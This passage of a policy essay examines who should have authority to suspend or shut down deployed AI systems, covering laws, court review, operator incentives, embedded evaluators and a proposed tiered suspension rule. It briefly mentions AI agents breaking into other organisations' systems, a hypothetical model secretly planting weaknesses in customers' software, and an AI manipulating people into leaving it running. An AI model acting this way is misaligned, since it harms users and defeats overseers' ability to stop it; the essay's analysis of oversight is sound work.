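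The database contains only reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include a shutdown that quietly prevented harm. It also does not show whether stopping the system would have been worthwhile. A recommendation system that spread one false story may have been useful to millions of people, but a count of incidents in which the system was not stopped does not distinguish it from a program that did only harm.

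### Must an authority weigh the harm of stopping?

None of the AI laws in force that Perez counts appears to expressly require authorities to weigh a system's danger against the harm a shutdown would do to its users. Some leave room for it. For example, a Korean hospital might argue that its patients' safety is "good cause" to refuse a shutdown. EU market authorities must use their powers proportionately, but the general regulation on market surveillance requires them to consider the harm from breaking the rules, without mentioning any harm that enforcement could cause.

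Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary must consider, when writing the general rules, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider gradual steps, such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An emergency order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary could meet that requirement by matching the response to the danger, without asking who relied on the system. Requiring the Secretary to consider disruption when issuing emergency orders too would close this gap.

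US law on medical devices shows how a legislature can require a regulator to weigh the harm of removing a product. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but the order must leave the device in hospitals if the agency determines that removing it would be a greater risk to health. This rule already applies to AI software that legally counts as a medical device. A general-purpose model that summarises patient records may not count as one, even if the hospital depends on it just as much.

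### How courts review an order to stop

American courts consider the harm of stopping an activity when they decide whether to issue an injunction against it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's sonar training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking such an injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. It ruled for the navy because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the whales. A court deciding whether to stop an AI system could likewise consider the harm to patients in a hospital that depends on it.

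If an agency has already ordered the stop, a court usually decides only whether the agency gave good reasons. The drilling halt after the Deepwater Horizon disaster failed this test at first. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010), a district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. A company could make the same objection to an order that stopped all its models because of a flaw in one.

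The drilling companies gained little from this victory. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the original order. Courts may have even less influence over an order like the one against Fable 5, since US export-control law exempts most decisions from the usual court review.

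EU courts apply a fuller test of proportionality. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice said that authorities must choose the least onerous suitable measure, and that its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims. A shutdown's effect on patients could count as such a disadvantage. But the court also said it would overturn this kind of policy choice only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate, so a regulator with a plausible reason would usually win.

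A hospital might not be able to bring that case. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the company could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but anyone else would have to show that the decision affected them directly and individually. A hospital that was one of thousands of customers would probably fail this test. It would then have to rely on the company to argue its patients' case, and a company that had already decided to replace the model might not sue.

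## Who should make the decision, and should the operator give it away?

Few laws let a government stop a running AI system, so the operator usually makes the decision. The operator knows the system best and can stop it fastest, but loses money by doing so.

### Why an operator may wait too long

The Second Thoughts blog essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that whoever controls the off switch will be reluctant to use it. A shutdown hurts particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they have lost. Everyone else gains only a lower chance of some unknown disaster. If the shutdown works, the disaster never happens, so the operator gets the blame for the disruption and cannot prove that it prevented anything.

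Evidence of a new danger is also easy to discount. A company's staff act every day on their reasons for keeping the service running, while the reason to stop is unfamiliar and confusing. They can always justify waiting for one more test. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. Managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move the rocket. The rocket survived, but the crew of the space shuttle Challenger died in 1986 after NASA's leaders launched despite explicit warnings about the cold. People remember delays in stopping that ended badly better than those that turned out fine, so we can't infer from these cases how often operators wait too long.

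The earlier example of the AI service shows how the conflict of interest works. With a disruption cost of 5 and 80% recovery after a restart, suspension was the best choice for society if a dangerous service would do harm of more than 163. Suppose the operator receives 30% of the service's value and bears 30% of the disruption cost, but would pay for only 10% of the harm. The harm that would persuade the operator to suspend is then:

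163 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 489

If the harm is 200, society would be better off with a suspension, but the operator would be better off continuing. Making the operator pay for more of the harm would bring its threshold closer to society's.

The same reasoning implies that some operators will shut systems down too early. A company that would pay for most of the harm from a product but earns little from it has a reason to withdraw it even if users badly need it. This may partly explain why Glaxo Wellcome withdrew Lotronex even though the FDA had offered to let severely affected patients keep taking it.

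### What OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped so far

The voluntary stops of 2026 mainly affected training, tests and unreleased models. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They did so after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Slower training delays future models and may help a rival catch up, but it doesn't take a working service away from anyone, so the slowdowns are weak evidence of how either company would treat a model that hospitals rely on.

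Earlier events involving public services are not much more informative. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could restore the previous version. In June 2026 Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 running until the government's request became a legal order. Anthropic thought the danger was minor, and it may have been right. But it also had a commercial interest in keeping the models online, so outsiders could not tell which reason it had acted on.

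In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice if AI became unsafe to build, or why he expects to stop if he did notice.

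The companies' written policies are mostly about training and releasing new models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covered models already in use. If Anthropic could not quickly give such a model the safeguards it needed, it had to replace the model with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic's main promises of restraint in it have been about when to delay a new model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before OpenAI released a highly capable model. OpenAI's leaders decided whether to release it, and the board could reverse their decision.

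The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers models in use. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to ensure that any problems are "remediated", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted terms do not specify when a company must take a model offline to fix a problem.

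### Why people may not believe a promise to stop

A company can sincerely promise to stop and later change its mind. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety protections, by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version described the abilities that would require ASL-4. But the company had dropped a promise to specify the tests that would give early warning of those abilities.

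The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why even a well-meaning government has this problem. They imagined a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government announces that it will not build dams to protect anyone who does. But people expect the government to protect them once enough houses are there, so they build. A dam is then the government's best remaining choice, even though its original plan was good.

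People who depend on an AI system are in a similar position, because they decide whether to maintain a fallback before they know whether the operator will stop. Suppose the harm from a dangerous service is again 200, and that a fallback costs users 2 and reduces their disruption cost from 20 to 5:

| What users expect | What they do | The operator's best choice for society | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
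| The operator will suspend the service at the first serious warning | Maintain a fallback, which saves them 15 | Suspend | 0.2 |
| The operator will stop only once everyone knows the service is dangerous | Go without a fallback, which would save them only 1.5 on average | Continue | −3 |

Both expectations prove correct, but the first leads to a better result. A believable promise to stop is valuable even if the operator never has to keep it, because it gives users a reason to prepare.

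### Giving the decision to someone stricter

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who does not feel the same temptation. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Governments are tempted to promise low inflation and then allow more of it to boost the economy. In a simple version of Rogoff's model, a central banker produces:

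inflation = k/λ − ε/(1 + λ)

Here λ is how strongly the banker dislikes inflation, k is how far the government's target for output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and ε is an unexpected boost to output. A larger λ reduces the constant inflation caused by the temptation to break the promise. But it also makes the banker respond less to unexpected events, even when a response would help. Rogoff therefore concluded that the best central banker is stricter than the public, but not infinitely strict.

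The person who decides whether to shut down an AI system should worry about catastrophe more than the operator does, but should still respond to news about users. An official who cared only about catastrophe might ignore a hospital's warning that its backup had just failed.

Central banks offer some encouraging evidence for giving the decision to an independent body. Alesina and Summers found in 1993 that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. But voters who dislike inflation may also be more willing to accept an independent bank, so independence may not have caused all of the difference.

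Decisions to shut down AI systems would be harder to delegate than monetary policy. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so the public can see whether a central banker is doing the job. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the public would find it hard to tell a prudent official from an obstructive one.

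Whoever takes over the decision may also lack expertise or be slow. Unless someone can overrule or dismiss them, they may not have to answer for their mistakes. Over time, they may come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. The outside experts whom AI companies have recently let in have already faced some of these problems.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors can look but not stop

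Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every leading AI company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training, but their job would not include ordering a shutdown. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors represent agencies that can issue binding orders.

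Under the White House accord, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls are working, but cannot order a stop. A committee of the company's board receives the results and must make sure any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* confirms that the accord is not legally enforceable, so the companies cannot be sued for breaking it.

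In October Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the kind of access Amodei had described. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. METR still cannot see customer data, so it may learn a great deal about how dangerous a model is but much less about which hospitals and businesses would suffer if it were shut down.

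Redactions can also make an evaluator's conclusions hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that might help other developers. The report was not about stopping a service, but if a stop order were based on similarly redacted evidence, hospitals would have to accept severe disruption largely on trust.

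OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the promise. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. The first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so they will reveal little about dangers that appear only after years of public use.

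Studying only finished models would be worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Evaluators with deep access are probably the best outside source of evidence for a shutdown. But they depend on the company for that access, and sometimes for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

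Companies could agree in advance that certain findings by an evaluator would automatically trigger a stop, so the evaluator would not need the power to order one. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one such arrangement, in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails.

### Comparing the candidates

No candidate does well on every measure. The table shows my reading of the main strengths and weaknesses:

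| Decision-maker | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Full access, but depends on managers for evidence | Hours or days | To shareholders or the company's mission | The company's revenue |
| Independent evaluator | Strong on the model, weak on its users | Hours if already embedded, otherwise weeks | Mainly through published findings | Dependence on the company for access or money |
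| Regulator | Varies widely | Hours, if it has emergency powers | To elected politicians and courts | Politics and lobbying |
| Court | Depends on witnesses | Days to years | Public reasons and appeals | Hears mainly from the parties to the case |
| Panel with a voting rule | Can combine several kinds | Days | Published votes and reasons | Whoever appoints the members |
| Users' vote | Users know what they would lose | Weeks | None | People who don't use the system have no say |
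| Automatic trigger | Limited to what its designers foresaw | Seconds | Through its designers | Whoever sets the threshold |
| Advice from an AI system | Broad, but hard to check | Minutes | None of its own | Its training, and perhaps a shared flaw |

A board with the legal authority to make a decision may be unable to enforce it in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure. His departure would probably have ended a deal that let senior employees sell shares and reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. Although the dispute was apparently about whether the board could control Altman rather than about a dangerous model, a board that ordered a shutdown would face similar pressure. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay replied that people turned against the board only once it was clear that the board had no convincing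 reason. If so, whoever orders a shutdown needs both the authority to act and evidence they can show to others.

A regulator can resist pressure from the company's employees and investors more easily than the company can. In June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Such rules could favor a large company, which can afford compliance costs that might exclude a smaller rival. A government should also have to publish its reasons, because when Fable 5 was suspended, outsiders could not tell whether officials gave the order because of the danger or because they were irritated with Anthropic.

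A user vote would give the decision to people who benefit from the system, when many of the people it could harm have never used it. The campaign that helped to bring back GPT-4o showed how strongly some customers felt, but gave OpenAI little information about the model's safety. Users should still have a say on how disruptive a shutdown would be, because a nurse knows better than any evaluator what would happen in her department without the model.

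O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond. They also want people to be able to act when monitoring misses a problem or a decision needs careful thought. For a system with many dependent users, an automatic switch to an older model is safer than an automatic shutdown, because the shutdown would happen whether or not an emergency department had its paper forms ready.

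An AI system could gather evidence quickly and estimate how many users a shutdown would affect. But it might share a flaw with the model under investigation, especially if the same company trained both. The two language models that coded incidents for Perez often disagreed about whether anyone could have stopped the system. The Second Thoughts essay also suggests that a dangerous AI system might manipulate people into leaving it on. An AI adviser should therefore come from a different developer than the model under investigation, and people should be able to check its evidence without its help.

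### A rule that divides the decision

An operator should always be able to suspend its own system. What it should give up is the exclusive right to keep the system running after someone else has produced serious evidence of danger. One way to arrange this is to require more agreement as the consequences become harder to reverse:

1. **Short suspension.** The operator, a regulator or an independent evaluator may each suspend the system for 72 hours, with written reasons. Critical users get a few hours to move to their fallbacks, unless the danger makes even that unsafe.
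2. **Extension.** A panel of five independent experts hears from the operator and dependent users. Three must vote to extend the suspension, for up to 30 days at a time.
3. **Restart.** When the panel extends a suspension, it publishes what the operator must show before the system can return and who will test it. It withholds only details that would help attackers.
4. **Deletion.** All five members and a court must agree before anyone destroys the last copy of the weights.

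*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some of the same elements for a single large project to build advanced AI. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause, and the project would need a positive case for safety before moving to its next stage.

Someone also has to control the restart. About a week after withdrawing its chatbot Tay in 2016, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing. The mistake did little harm, but the same one with a dangerous model could be much worse.

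The error rates from the earlier discussion of voting show how the divided rule might perform. Each body or panel member has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous and a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and all of them err independently:

| Rule | Safe system suspended for 72 hours | Safe system suspended for longer | Dangerous system suspended for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one body can start a suspension | 10% | 0.1% | 59% |
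| Any of three bodies can start it | 27% | 0.2% | 81% |
| Any of three can start it, and the panel learns more in the 72 hours | 27% | 0.2% | 96% |

The last row assumes that three days of investigation reduce each panel member's chance of missing a danger from 30% to 10%. Without a short suspension, a majority vote by the same panel would stop 84% of dangerous systems, but the systems would keep running until the panel met. In reality, the bodies would read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so all these rules would probably perform worse than the table suggests.

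### If the alarm is false

Suppose a regulator learns on a Friday evening of a way around the safeguards of a model that six hospitals use for triage notes. It suspends the model, and the hospitals switch to paper. By Sunday, testers find that several freely available models would help an attacker just as much. Only one panel member votes for an extension, so the model returns on Monday evening. The hospitals have paid for three days of overtime and postponed some appointments. By comparison, the suspension of Fable 5 had no time limit, and its users waited nearly three weeks.

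The time limit would be useless if the regulator could issue a new order on the same evidence as soon as the first one expired. The US government did something similar when it replaced its drilling ban after losing in court. A second suspension should therefore require new evidence or the panel's consent.

Even short suspensions become disruptive if they are frequent. With four scares a year about a safe system, the rule would cause about one needless suspension a year. Hospitals might accept this, especially since it would let them practice using their fallbacks, but a payment processor might not. Requiring two of the three bodies to agree would cut the chance of a needless suspension per scare from 27% to about 3%. But it would also cut the share of dangerous systems suspended for longer from 81% to 66%, if the panel learns nothing in the meantime. The right choice depends on how much harm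 a missed danger would do.

### If the danger is real and found late

Suppose the hospitals have used the model for four years when an evaluator discovers that it has been hiding weaknesses in software it writes for customers. The evaluator can suspend the model immediately, without waiting for the operator to accept the evidence. This is the main advantage of the divided rule in this case, because an operator with four years of customers has a lot to lose by agreeing.

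Three days will not be enough to find all the affected software or restore the hospitals' old routines. The panel would have to extend the suspension and decide whether the hospitals may keep using the model for triage notes on isolated computers. If the model is faulty only when it writes software, this might be reasonable as long as nurses check every note. But if the model is deliberately sabotaging its users, nobody can trust its notes either. Some departments might have to close while staff relearn the work, and the panel might hesitate to order this for the same reasons an operator would.

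If nobody has maintained a fallback, the divided rule cannot provide one. It can make the delay visible, because every month the panel must vote again and explain what the operator has still not shown. Suspending the model does not remove the hidden weaknesses in customers' software, so the operator has to warn customers and help them with repairs. The model's stored weights would be useful evidence of what it did, which is a reason to preserve them despite the danger.

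When all five panel members vote, at least three must favour either an extension or a restart. But if one member is absent and the other four are still evenly divided after 72 hours, the model would automatically return to service. That default protects users from an indefinite suspension, which makes sense for a service whose worst failure is serious but limited. If the model could cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to keep it suspended until a replacement member can vote.

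### Making it hard to take the decision back

An operator that voluntarily gives away a decision can usually take it back. If Anthropic ended METR's access, for example, METR could complain publicly but would no longer see the evidence. Users would then face Kydland and Prescott's problem again, because they would have to guess whether the operator will still honour the arrangement when it becomes expensive.

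A contract can help if the model runs on other companies' machines. The operator could instruct its cloud companies to carry out the panel's orders, and agree to give a year's notice before cancelling this instruction. The operator then could not escape an order it disliked by changing its policy overnight. This would not work for an operator that runs the model entirely in its own data centres.

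A law is more dependable, though legislators can change it too. Perez proposes a law that would require the means of stopping an AI agent to be maintained at every point where someone could halt it, and would create emergency authority over the infrastructure the agent runs on. Independent evaluators and supervising authorities would also have an enforceable right to see the evidence a stop depends on, so METR's access at Anthropic would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

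Operators may have reasons to accept such a law. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to slow the development of automated AI research. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, with a third party's support. Similarly, if an outside decision-maker ordered a shutdown, the operator could tell angry customers that the decision was not its own, and the decision-maker could impose the same restriction on the operator's rivals.
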